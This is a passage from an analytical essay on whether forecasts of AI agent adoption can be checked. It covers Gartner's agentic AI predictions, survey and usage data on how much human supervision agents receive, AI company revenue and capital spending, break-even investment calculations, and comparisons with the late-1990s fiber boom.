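| June 2025 | "33% of enterprise software applications will include agentic AI" | 2028 | which applications to count, and what makes one agentic |
| June 2025 | "at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions will be made autonomously" | 2028 | what a decision is |
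| June 2025 | "Over 40% of agentic AI projects will be canceled" | end of 2027 | what counts as a project, and when it is canceled |
| August 2025 | 40% of enterprise applications "will be integrated with task-specific AI agents" | end of 2026 | the same as for the 33% forecast |
| March 2026 | "At least 80% of governments will deploy AI agents to automate routine decision-making" | 2028 | which governments to count, and how much each must automate |

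Gartner's press releases include no resolution criteria for these forecasts. The dates are also ambiguous, since "by 2028" can mean by the start or the end of that year.

Gartner's forecast about canceled projects is hard to check. A company usually knows when it has canceled something, but nobody keeps a public register of agent projects, and many will end without a formal decision. Gartner also doesn't give the usual cancellation rate for new software projects, so readers can't tell whether 40 percent would be unusually high.

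The share of business applications with agents depends on whether a scorer counts products or users. Suppose ten of 1,000 applications have 60 percent of all users, and only those ten add agents. The share is then 1 percent by product and 60 percent by user.

The two forecasts about applications are also hard to reconcile. Gartner put the share of applications with agentic AI at under 1 percent in 2024 and predicted 33 percent by 2028. Steady growth between those figures would give about 17 percent at the end of 2026. Two months after making that forecast, Gartner predicted that 40 percent would have "task-specific agents" by the end of 2026. Either the firm raised its forecast sharply over the summer or "task-specific agents" is a looser category than "agentic AI".

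Gartner changed its August press release after publishing it, making two of the forecasts easier to meet. CRN India's *Gartner Predicts 40% of Enterprise Apps Will Feature Task-Specific AI Agents* has what appears to be the original wording, in which "almost every" enterprise application would have an AI assistant by the end of 2025. Gartner's current version uses "most". In CIO&Leader's *Enterprise Apps Set for AI Agent Revolution as Gartner Predicts 40% Adoption*, agents "will drive" about 30 percent of revenue from business applications by 2035, but Gartner now calls this a best case that "could" happen. Gartner notes that it updated the release on September 5 but doesn't explain what it changed.

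The forecast for governments could cover only the 200 or so national governments, or also many thousands of cities and counties. On a generous reading, a government qualifies if one office uses one agent to sort applications. In the same release, Gartner predicted that by 2029, 70 percent of government agencies will require a "human in the loop" for all automated decisions that affect services to citizens. Gartner describes this as people keeping authority over exceptions, appeals and high-risk cases, so an agent could still handle a routine case alone. Even so, quoting only the 80 percent figure leaves out how much supervision Gartner expects.

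### What is a work decision?

The forecast about work decisions comes closest to measuring autonomy, but it is also the hardest to score. For example, a clerk might decide each day whether to pay 40 invoices. If an agent starts paying the ten smallest without asking, it makes 25 percent of the decisions but may control only 2 percent of the money. If the agent instead checks three details on every invoice and the clerk still approves each payment, and each check and approval counts as a decision, the agent makes 120 of 160 decisions, or 75 percent, but cannot make any payments.

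Gartner's starting point of 0 percent in 2024 adds another difficulty, because software was blocking suspicious card payments and reordering stock without human approval long before then. Gartner presumably excludes those decisions because the software was not agentic. If so, a company that replaces an old stock-ordering program with an agent raises the percentage, even though no decision has moved from a person to software.

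Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, Claude made about 30 percent of the planning decisions (what to do) and 80 percent of the execution decisions (how to do it). Both figures are well above Gartner's 15 percent, but they cover only sessions in which someone had already chosen to use an agent. The gap between them also shows how much the result depends on which decisions are counted.

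### Agent washing

Gartner itself warns of "agent washing", in which vendors relabel chatbots, assistants and older automation software as agents although the products can do little on their own. In June 2025 it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors claiming to sell agents actually did. Large software companies such as Salesforce and Oracle have spent billions of dollars on agents, according to Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025), so a competitor that offers only a chatbot risks looking out of date and has a motive to relabel it.

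Relabeling could make the 40 percent forecast come true without any new autonomy. Gartner estimated that fewer than 5 percent of enterprise applications had agents in August 2025, and it expected most to have an assistant by the end of that year. Out of 1,000 applications, that could mean just under 50 with agents and 600 with assistants. Vendors could then reach 400 by renaming about 350 of the assistants as agents, even if users still had to approve every action.

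Gartner's definitions rule this out, because they describe assistants as dependent on human input and agents as able to perform complex tasks from end to end. Somebody would still have to apply those definitions to each product. In April 2026, Gartner came closer to a usable test by distinguishing software that merely includes AI from software with "delegated authority to trigger actions across enterprise systems" (Gartner, 2026). A scorer could draw 200 applications at random from a published list and check whether an agent in each can issue a refund or change a customer's record without human approval. A result of 40 percent would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

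Even an application that passes this test may have little effect on how people work, because a company may never switch its agent on. Gartner's *Intelligent Agents in AI Really Can Work Alone. Here’s How* presents the 33 percent of applications with agentic AI as "enabling" the 15 percent of decisions made autonomously, but those decisions also depend on companies using the agents.

Agent washing distorts the cancellation forecast too. A company that abandons a relabeled chatbot adds to the number of canceled agent projects, but its decision is not evidence of how well real agents work.

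### Gartner's method and the hype cycle

Gartner does not explain in its press releases how it calculated any of the six percentages, though it refers paying clients to longer reports. The June 2025 release includes a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees. In it, 19 percent said their organization had invested significantly in agents, 42 percent reported conservative investments, and 31 percent were waiting or unsure. Webinar attendees are not a random sample of businesses, and their investments in January 2025 cannot show how many projects companies will cancel by 2027. In the fine print on its research, Gartner describes its publications as opinions that "should not be construed as statements of fact".

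Nucleus Research has never seen a track record from Gartner, but outsiders have checked Gartner's best-known product, the hype cycle. Since 1995 Gartner has published charts that place new technologies on a curve that climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment" and then rises slowly to a plateau of productive use. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, called the charts a "scorecard to separate hype from reality".

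The venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of Gartner's hype cycle charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016). His firm's summary, Icon Ventures' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*, says Gartner did "not that well" at prediction. Wikipedia's *Gartner hype cycle* cites an analysis of the charts since 2000, which found that few technologies went through an identifiable cycle and that Gartner failed to spot most of the important technologies early. It also cites a 2024 check by *The Economist*, which estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies pass through excitement and disappointment to wide use.

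Studies disagree about whether technologies follow Gartner's hype cycle. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the cycle in Gartner's own databases and found "incongruences". *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) notes that researchers had rarely managed to verify the model. But *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a study of 151 technologies in which most did follow the curve. The results may differ because researchers have not agreed on how to measure expectations. They have used news coverage, scientific publications and web searches, and a technology can peak in one of these but not in another.

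The technology writer David Gerard objects that advocates of failed technologies use the curve as proof that success will follow. Gartner forecasts the same pattern for agents, with many cancellations by the end of 2027 and agents in a third of applications by 2028. Cancellations would fit Gartner's account, but they would also happen if agents were simply failing, so they would be weak evidence of a coming recovery.

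### How long agents run before a person steps in

Researchers and companies have begun to measure how much autonomy agents have in real use. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). They analyzed the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot. In 68 percent of these systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47 percent it took fewer than five.

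Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Another only reads data and writes bug reports, which engineers review. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated test environment.

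A rough calculation shows why teams limit how long agents work without human review. If an agent gets each step right 98 percent of the time and one mistake spoils the result, it succeeds in 82 percent of ten-step tasks but only 36 percent of fifty-step tasks. Errors have less chance to build up when a person corrects the work every ten steps. Pan and colleagues' respondents named reliability as their main challenge, and the researchers suggest that human oversight may remain a deliberate design choice.

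The researchers recruited survey respondents through professional networks, events and an online course, so the results may not represent agents in general. Only 60 people answered the question about steps, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 points. The interviewed teams also used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which are now well out of date.

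Anthropic can observe what its customers' agents do, so it does not have to rely on developers' answers. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had barely changed in several months. But the longest 0.1 percent of turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and then became somewhat shorter.

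People also approved fewer individual actions as they gained experience. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users who had completed 750 sessions. At five sessions a working day, reaching 750 takes about seven months. Some of the difference may exist because people who never trusted the agent stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions.

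Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, though Anthropic sells the product and uses this finding to argue against rules that would require people to approve every action.

Anthropic also analyzed 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a program or sending a message) by agents that customers built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of them. Anthropic treats such estimates as upper limits because its AI classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. So in at least a quarter of the actions, no one was visibly involved. Some customers may review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it, and some of the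 actions were probably tests.

Only 0.8 percent of the actions in the sample appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions, and Anthropic's customers take far more actions than the sample contains.

### What official surveys show

National surveys cover ordinary businesses better, but they mostly measure the use of AI in general, not agents specifically. *AI Adoption Research*, commissioned by the British government's technology department (DSIT), is an exception. It is based on interviews with 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025. Of these businesses, 16 percent used AI, and 7 percent of those used agentic AI, or about 1 percent of all businesses. Among the AI users, 84 percent reported at least some human input or checking of the results, and 2 percent reported none.

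In a U.S. Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to January 2026, 18 percent of firms used AI, and two thirds of those used it only to support workers' tasks, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). The bureau reports in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) that the share of firms using AI stayed between 17 and 20 percent until early May. The ONS, Britain's official statistics office, reported 35 percent for June 2026, but only for firms with at least ten employees.

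| Survey | Period | Businesses using AI | How they use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, UK | February–May 2025 | 16% | 7% of users have agentic AI |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, US | November 2025–January 2026 | 18% | 66% of users only support workers' tasks |
| ONS, UK, ten or more employees | June 2026 | 35% | 10% of users use AI extensively |

These percentages depend heavily on whom surveyors ask and how. The ONS cites a survey of senior executives in which 78 percent of US firms used AI, more than four times the Census figure. It explains that executives tend to report any use anywhere in the company, and that larger firms use AI more. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the Census Bureau also changed its question in November 2025. The Bureau had asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about use in "any of its business functions", so figures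 from before and after are not directly comparable.

The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, and their recent answers have been accurate. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent planned to use it, and by the end of June use had reached that level. Late in 2025, just over 20 percent expected to use it within six months, and just over 21 percent did in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed. Firms were too optimistic in 2023, when they expected the share of users to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. Predicting six months ahead is easier than predicting three years ahead. Still, anyone can read the Census question, look up the sample and check the result, while Gartner's releases don't include comparable information.

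### The forecast for the end of 2026

Gartner predicted that 40 percent of enterprise applications will have task-specific agents by the end of 2026, which is less than four weeks away. The business surveys can't be used to check this prediction because they count firms rather than applications. A firm that uses fifty applications may have an agent in only one of them, and a popular application may include an agent that few customers use.

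If any feature that a vendor calls an agent counts as one, the forecast has probably come true or nearly so. Gartner expected most applications to have assistants, and vendors could relabel these as agents and had commercial reasons to do so. If an agent must be able to complete a whole task, the outcome is uncertain without a count of the products that can. If customers must also be using it without approving each step, 40 percent is very unlikely. In 2025 most deployed agents stopped within ten steps, and by mid-2026 only a tenth of British firms that used AI did so extensively.

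A sentence further down in Gartner's release makes the forecast even harder to disprove by giving the figure as "up to 40%". That wording would be accurate if the true share were 12 percent, and wrong only if the share exceeded 40 percent.

### Does adoption lag behind ability?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy slowly even if models improve quickly. They treat inventing a method, building useful products with it, and adoption of those products by people and organizations as separate steps. Adoption can go only as fast as workers learn new habits, managers reorganize work and lawmakers adapt the rules. They compare AI to the electrification of factories. Owners who only replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged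 their factories around small motors on individual machines.

The British figures fit this argument. The share of firms with ten or more employees that use AI nearly tripled, from 12 to 35 percent, between September 2023 and June 2026. But the average number of AI technologies per adopting firm rose only from 1.4 to 1.6, which suggests that most firms have added a tool without changing much else.

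Anthropic also sees a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50 percent success rate, while only about one in a thousand Claude Code turns lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic admits that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because an AI may need only minutes for work that takes a person hours. The steady growth in the length of the longest turns is better evidence. If the models' ability had been the main limit, the length should have jumped with each new model. Users' growing trust and improvements to the product probably mattered too.

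Coding is the main counterexample to the idea that organizations need decades to rearrange their work. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. By June, the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025, and Claude Code users were spending an average of 20 hours a week with it. In well under a year, OpenAI's research organization went from using agents modestly to running them for more hours than its staff worked.

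Programmers, however, have the unusual advantage of being able to run the code, test it automatically and restore the old version if it fails. The developers of the AI insurance agent in Pan and colleagues' study learn of a mistake only when the company loses money or a patient's approval is delayed. Software accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and no other field made up more than a few percent.

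The disagreement is therefore partly about what is holding the other fields back. If the main obstacle is that people cannot easily check an agent's work, then more reliable models and better tests could speed up adoption within a year or two, as they seem to have done in coding. If the main obstacle is how organizations work, better models will help much less. There is evidence for both. British businesses that had not adopted AI most often said that they had not identified a need for it or lacked the skills, and a better model does not automatically solve either problem. But between October 2025 and April 2026, writing and data analysis grew from about 10 to 20 percent of Claude Code sessions, and management, sales and law were among the fastest-growing occupations outside software.

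The delay inside a single company may also be shorter than the electric factory suggests. In DSIT's survey, 71 percent of businesses that had adopted AI had considered it for about a year first. The figure excludes businesses that were still deciding, and ChatGPT had been available for less than two and a half years, so few firms could have reported a long delay over generative AI. It also covers only the time until a company starts using AI, not the further time it takes to let an agent act without approval. Even among programmers, most experienced users did not let agents do this in most of their sessions.

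## Company revenue and capital spending as signals

Companies report revenue and capital spending in dollars and for fixed periods, so forecasts of them are much easier to score than Gartner's forecasts of agent adoption. Anthropic has earned far more revenue than it told investors to expect, and the AI chip market has grown larger than analysts predicted. How much either fact shows about autonomy depends on whether customers would have spent as much if people had kept approving everything AI does.

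### Anthropic's revenue projections

Early in 2025, Anthropic projected revenue for the year of $2 billion in its base case and $4 billion in its optimistic case, according to The Information. By December, its optimistic figure was $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry. Anthropic then projected up to $18 billion for 2026, The Information reported. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first six months of 2026 (Kitson, 2026, *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*) and another $17 billion in the third quarter, according to its amended securities filing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anthropic therefore passed its $18 billion projection for the year in July.

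| Period | When projected | Projected revenue | Result | Result / projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, base case | early 2025 | $2 billion | about $4.5 billion | 2.3 |
| 2025, optimistic case | early 2025 | $4 billion | about $4.5 billion | 1.1 |
| 2026 | early 2026 | up to $18 billion | $33.3 billion in nine months | over 1.8 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | after the first quarter | $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion | 1.06 |

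The quarterly projection in The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* was close because it was made only a few months ahead. The $55 billion projection for 2027 already looks low, since third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion.

These errors are in the opposite direction from those in Anthropic's public predictions about technology. Dario Amodei's prediction about AI-written code had a delay ratio of at least 2, while the company's revenue projections were too low by up to about a factor of 2. The difference in audience may explain some of this, since bold public remarks attract attention, while a company that asks the same investors for money every few months has good reason to set targets it can beat.

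Anthropic also seems to have believed its projections, because acting on them cost it money. A company has to reserve computing power long before customers arrive, and if it expects too few, it has to buy the rest at short notice. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It mainly blamed short-term commitments for computing power, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, in the newsletter taekim, argues that underestimating demand is likely to hurt Anthropic.

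Two very successful companies are a biased sample, however. In late 2025 or 2026, every other company that mainly develops AI models had less than $1 billion in annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve), according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Some of those companies presumably showed investors ambitious projections too, but the press rarely reports how those projections turned out.

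### Missed margins and a weaker quarter at OpenAI

Both companies did worse at forecasting their costs. They sold more than expected, but serving customers took a larger share of revenue than they had forecast. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for an AI company is mostly the cost of running its models. OpenAI forecast a gross margin of 46 percent for 2025 and got 33 percent, down from 40 percent the year before, according to The Information. Anthropic expected 40 percent, up from minus 94 percent in 2024 but 10 percentage points below its earlier goal.

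OpenAI probably came close to its 2025 revenue target of $13 billion, since its annualized revenue was about $10 billion in the middle of the year and $21 billion at the end. But in the second quarter of 2026 its revenue grew only 18 percent, to $6.7 billion, and its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. At that quarterly rate, revenue would grow 1.9-fold in a year, a little less than the 2.2-fold growth OpenAI had reportedly budgeted for 2026. According to the same article, OpenAI has signed computing deals that assume hundreds of billions of dollars in yearly revenue.

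Annualized revenue can be misleading. OpenAI's was over $40 billion in August, but its second-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $27 billion. Faster growth after new models in July explains some of the gap. The *Wall Street Journal* reporter who obtained the quarterly results complained of "a lot of vague ARR [annual recurring revenue] numbers". Anthropic's figures are more consistent. Its annualized revenue was reportedly $65 billion at the end of July, and its revenue for one quarter multiplied by four is $68 billion.

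Anthropic and OpenAI also count revenue differently. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 and lists the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of some of these sales. Switching to OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's revenue by 6 to 10 percent, according to a source in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*. That reduction would be far too small to close the gap between the two companies' revenues.

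### Extending the trend

Epoch AI fitted a constant growth rate to Anthropic's and OpenAI's annualized revenue since each first reached $1 billion. Anthropic's had grown about tenfold a year and OpenAI's about 3.4-fold. Epoch AI warned that growth this fast often slows as companies get bigger, and noted that both companies were planning for slower growth. Anthropic projected growth of at most fourfold for 2026. The table applies these rates to the annualized revenue each company had at the start of the year.

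| | Start of 2026 | At the company's planned rate | On Epoch AI's trend | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, end of July | $9 billion | $20 billion | $34 billion | $65 billion |
| OpenAI, late August | $21 billion | $35 billion | $47 billion | over $40 billion |

The comparison is rough because the companies planned revenue for the whole year rather than a monthly rate. For Anthropic, the simple trend still came much closer to actual revenue than the plan did, though it was too low by almost half. OpenAI's revenue was between its plan and the trend, probably slightly closer to the plan.

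Epoch AI also estimated that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in revenue in August 2026, with a 90 percent interval from February 2026 to April 2027. Anthropic's revenue was lower than OpenAI's in the first quarter and higher in the second, so it overtook OpenAI a few months before the central estimate. Epoch AI had found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed since July 2025, to sevenfold a year. A forecast that relied on this slowdown would have put the date in December and been less accurate.

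The two companies' combined annualized revenue grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and by August 2026 it was growing 7.5-fold a year. You and Bye suggest that growth sped up because coding agents may have become good enough to pass a critical threshold around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. They compare this to the launch of ChatGPT, which helped OpenAI's revenue grow more than tenfold in 2023 before growth slowed to threefold the next year.

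On that reading, revenue growth could soon slow again unless models pass another threshold, such as handling large projects or automating office work outside programming. You and Bye also take seriously the possibility that each improvement in the models attracts new customers, in which case growth could last much longer. Growth did show some signs of slowing. Combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again, though You and Bye warn that the dates and figures are too uncertain to take literally. Anthropic's quarterly growth also fell, from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third.

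### What a bill shows about autonomy

Coding agents probably brought in much of the new revenue, but that doesn't mean customers stopped supervising them. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes, and a smaller part comes from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). If a job uses two million tokens at $5 per million, the bill is $10 whether a programmer approves every change or lets the agent finish alone. If the agent fails twice and starts over each time, the bill is $30, so a less reliable agent can earn more.

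Anthropic's own data suggest that revenue depends little on how much people supervise AI. Its annualized revenue more than doubled, from $4 billion in July 2025 to over $9 billion in January 2026. Yet in the later part of that period, the median Claude Code turn barely changed in length, although the longest turns grew longer.

Supervised agents can also be very expensive. The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of computing a day while still directing the work. Revenue per user is therefore a poor way to tell supervised use from unsupervised use.

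Prices tied to results would be more informative. When the software company Intercom launched its customer service agent Fin in 2023, it charged 99 cents for each question the agent resolved. The seller isn't paid if an employee has to take over, so its revenue depends on how often the agent manages alone. By the logic of Spence's model, a seller would find this price much harder to offer if its agent were unreliable. But questions about deliveries and passwords are usually low-risk, and success with them doesn't show that a bank would let an agent approve loans.

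### What the data center builders are spending

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). These plans total up to $740 billion. The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the expected total for the big cloud companies at nearly $700 billion, so plans have grown during the year.

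Commitments for later years are larger. Those four companies and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. It says long-term capacity will replace expensive short-term capacity, so some of this spending is meant to serve existing customers more cheaply.

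AI chips are becoming more powerful as well as more numerous. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while computing capacity in general grew 2.6-fold.

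Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, use projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many AI chips companies could build and how many agents each chip could run. High-bandwidth memory is the component that limits production of these chips. If agents based on today's best models ran day and night on all of the chips, they would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

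These numbers provide one link between capital spending and autonomy. If companies used all the hardware to run agents, they could not find enough people to watch each one, so most agents would have to act without step-by-step approval. But the hardware may never run that many agents. Companies also use it to train models, answer chatbot questions and choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the most advanced models. Li and Bye themselves say that the supply of agents could outgrow demand.

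### How confident an investor has to be

It is tempting to read $740 billion as proof that well-informed companies are sure agents will work. A simple calculation shows how little confidence such a bet can require. Suppose a data center costs *C*. If customers adopt agents on a large scale, it will be worth *V*. If they don't, it will still be worth a salvage value *S*, because it can run chatbots or the owner can rent it out. An investor who gives large-scale adoption a probability *p* breaks even when *pV* + (1 − *p*)*S* = *C*, which gives

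*p* = (*C* − *S*) / (*V* − *S*).

With a cost of 100, a salvage value of 60 and a success value of 400, the break-even probability of success, *p*, is 40 / 340, or about 12 percent. An investor who thinks agents will probably disappoint should still build if they put the chance of success above 12 percent.

The salvage value greatly affects how confident the investor needs to be. If the building and chips would be worthless without agents, the investor must think success is at least 25 percent likely, but if they would still be worth 90, about 3 percent is enough. The salvage value currently appears to be high because existing customers want more computing power than companies can supply. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply.

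A company that fears being left behind may invest at an even lower probability of success. Suppose it will lose 200 from its existing business if agents succeed and it hasn't built them, because rivals will take its customers. The break-even probability is then 40 / 540, or about 7 percent. A search company or a seller of office software could easily be in this position.

The calculation gives only a minimum for how likely investors think success is. An investor who thinks success is 15 percent likely and one who thinks it is 90 percent likely both build, and an outsider cannot tell them apart. The companies that spend the most are also likely to be the most optimistic, so their spending overstates what a typical well-informed person believes. Reasonable bets can also fail, which may be what happened to the driverless car investors who lost billions.

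### How much revenue the spending needs

The other useful calculation asks what customers would have to pay for the investment to succeed. Each year, the owner has to recover part of the cost before the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete, and earn a return on the money:

revenue needed per year = spending × (1 / asset life + required return) / margin.

Margin here means the share of revenue left after running costs such as electricity and staff, but before the cost of the equipment. If the equipment lasts five years, investors want 10 percent a year and the margin is 50 percent, spending of $740 billion requires $740 billion × (0.2 + 0.1) / 0.5, or $444 billion of revenue a year. If the equipment lasts only three years, the required revenue rises to about $640 billion a year. Including the $410 billion spent in 2025 raises the five-year figure to $690 billion a year.

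For comparison, You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole market for generative AI is approaching $200 billion a year. The companies don't need the money yet, although their spending looks reckless next to that figure. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion annualized by the end of 2027, according to Li and Bye. If the market only doubles each year, it would take almost two years to reach $690 billion, and the companies will have spent much more by then. Some of the spending also pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud services, which this calculation wrongly counts as AI spending.

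Annual revenue could reach $444 billion without autonomous agents. About 185 million people could pay $200 a month for a supervised assistant, or about 3 million people could use agents as heavily as the median OpenAI researcher does, at $150,000 a year each, while still directing the work. Neither is close to happening, but both show that people could still be approving what AI does even if the investments are very successful.

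Li and Bye's estimate of what the hardware could earn is much higher, at $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year if a fifth of the computing power served paying customers at current prices. They read this as a sign that companies may be building for faster growth than the trend. Current prices are unlikely to last, though. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, price cuts and contract discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million.

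### The fiber boom of the late 1990s

Investors have been badly wrong about a similar build-out before. In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid vast amounts of fiber-optic cable because they expected internet traffic to grow extremely fast. Executives at one of them, WorldCom, said traffic was doubling every 100 days, which is more than twelvefold growth a year, and the US Department of Commerce repeated the claim in 1998. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, in *Internet traffic growth* (2003), found that traffic had grown that fast in 1995 and 1996 but had since slowed to doubling about once a year. Over four years, the faster rate multiplies traffic by about 25,000 and the slower one by 16.

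New equipment also let the companies send many colors of light through a single fiber, each carrying separate data, so they needed far fewer fibers than they had planned for. In 2002 the research firm TeleGeography estimated that companies were using less than 3 percent of US fiber. The cable operator Global Crossing went bankrupt that January, and WorldCom followed in July.

Global Crossing listed assets of about $22 billion when it failed. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5 percent of it for $250 million, which valued the whole company at about $400 million. The cables still worked, but many other telecom companies were selling theirs at the same time. In the break-even formula, an investor who counts on a salvage value of 60 and gets 10 should have required a 23 percent chance of success instead of 12 percent. A data center owner who plans to rent out unused chips has the same problem,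 because a collapse in demand for agents would leave every owner with chips to rent.

Today's AI companies have customers waiting for capacity, whereas most fiber was still unused when the telecom crash came. But AI chips keep their value for years rather than decades, so their owners can't wait as long for demand to catch up. Better chips and software can also create a surplus without new construction, as better optical equipment did for fiber. Such improvements account for the gap between 4.6-fold growth in the capacity to run agents and 2.6-fold growth in general computing capacity.

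A crash would hurt investors, but it might not delay autonomy much. Cheap fiber left over from the telecom boom later helped make online video affordable. A surplus of chips would make agents cheaper to run, at least until the chips became outdated. Customers might then try agents on tasks that don't justify the price today. Falling share prices would therefore be weak evidence that agents don't work.

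### Chip forecasts were too low

Forecasters overestimated internet traffic, but so far they have underestimated the market for AI chips. *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026), written for the analyst firm Creative Strategies, reviews forecasts from that firm and others.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Outcome / forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024: all chip sales in 2024 | $645 billion | $630.5 billion | 0.98 |
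| January 2024: all chip sales in 2025 | $718 billion | $795.6 billion | 1.11 |
| Late 2023: memory chip sales in 2024 | $130 billion | $165 billion | 1.27 |
| June 2023: AI computing chips in 2027 | $125 billion | Nvidia sold $75.2 billion in one quarter of 2026 | not due |

Nvidia's figure covers all its data center products, including networking equipment and complete systems, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 2027 forecast. But a year of sales at that level would come to about $300 billion, or 2.4 times the forecast for the entire market. The forecasts for all chips look much better because AI chips were a fairly small part of the total, so a forecaster could be badly wrong about AI chips and still be nearly right about the whole industry.

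Bajarin separates outcomes from revised forecasts. Creative Strategies now projects $770 billion for AI chips in 2027, but that is also a forecast, so it doesn't prove that the old one was six times too low. The firm also sells research to investors in this market, and Bajarin ends by asking whether it is still not bullish enough.

According to Bajarin, the main error in early forecasts was to underestimate how much computing agents need. The forecasts were based on how many companies would train large models and how many chips each would buy. They largely left out the demand from running those models after training, when an agent may take hundreds of steps to do one task.

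Adoption forecasts, by contrast, were too high. In an early survey, chief technology officers expected nearly all companies to have AI in production by the end of 2024, but later surveys put the share at 30 percent in 2024 and 39 percent in 2025. In another 2024 survey, 52 percent of respondents had at least one AI application live, but only 10 percent had AI in production at scale. People underestimated companies' hardware purchases and overestimated how quickly companies would reorganize their work around AI. Anyone using chip sales to predict autonomy would have forecast too few sales and assumed too strong a link between sales and autonomy.

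### Why spending is a loose guide to ability

Even if investors are right about demand, model capability doesn't rise in simple proportion to spending. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The paper responds to a proposal from OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to limit AI development partly by pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and write code.

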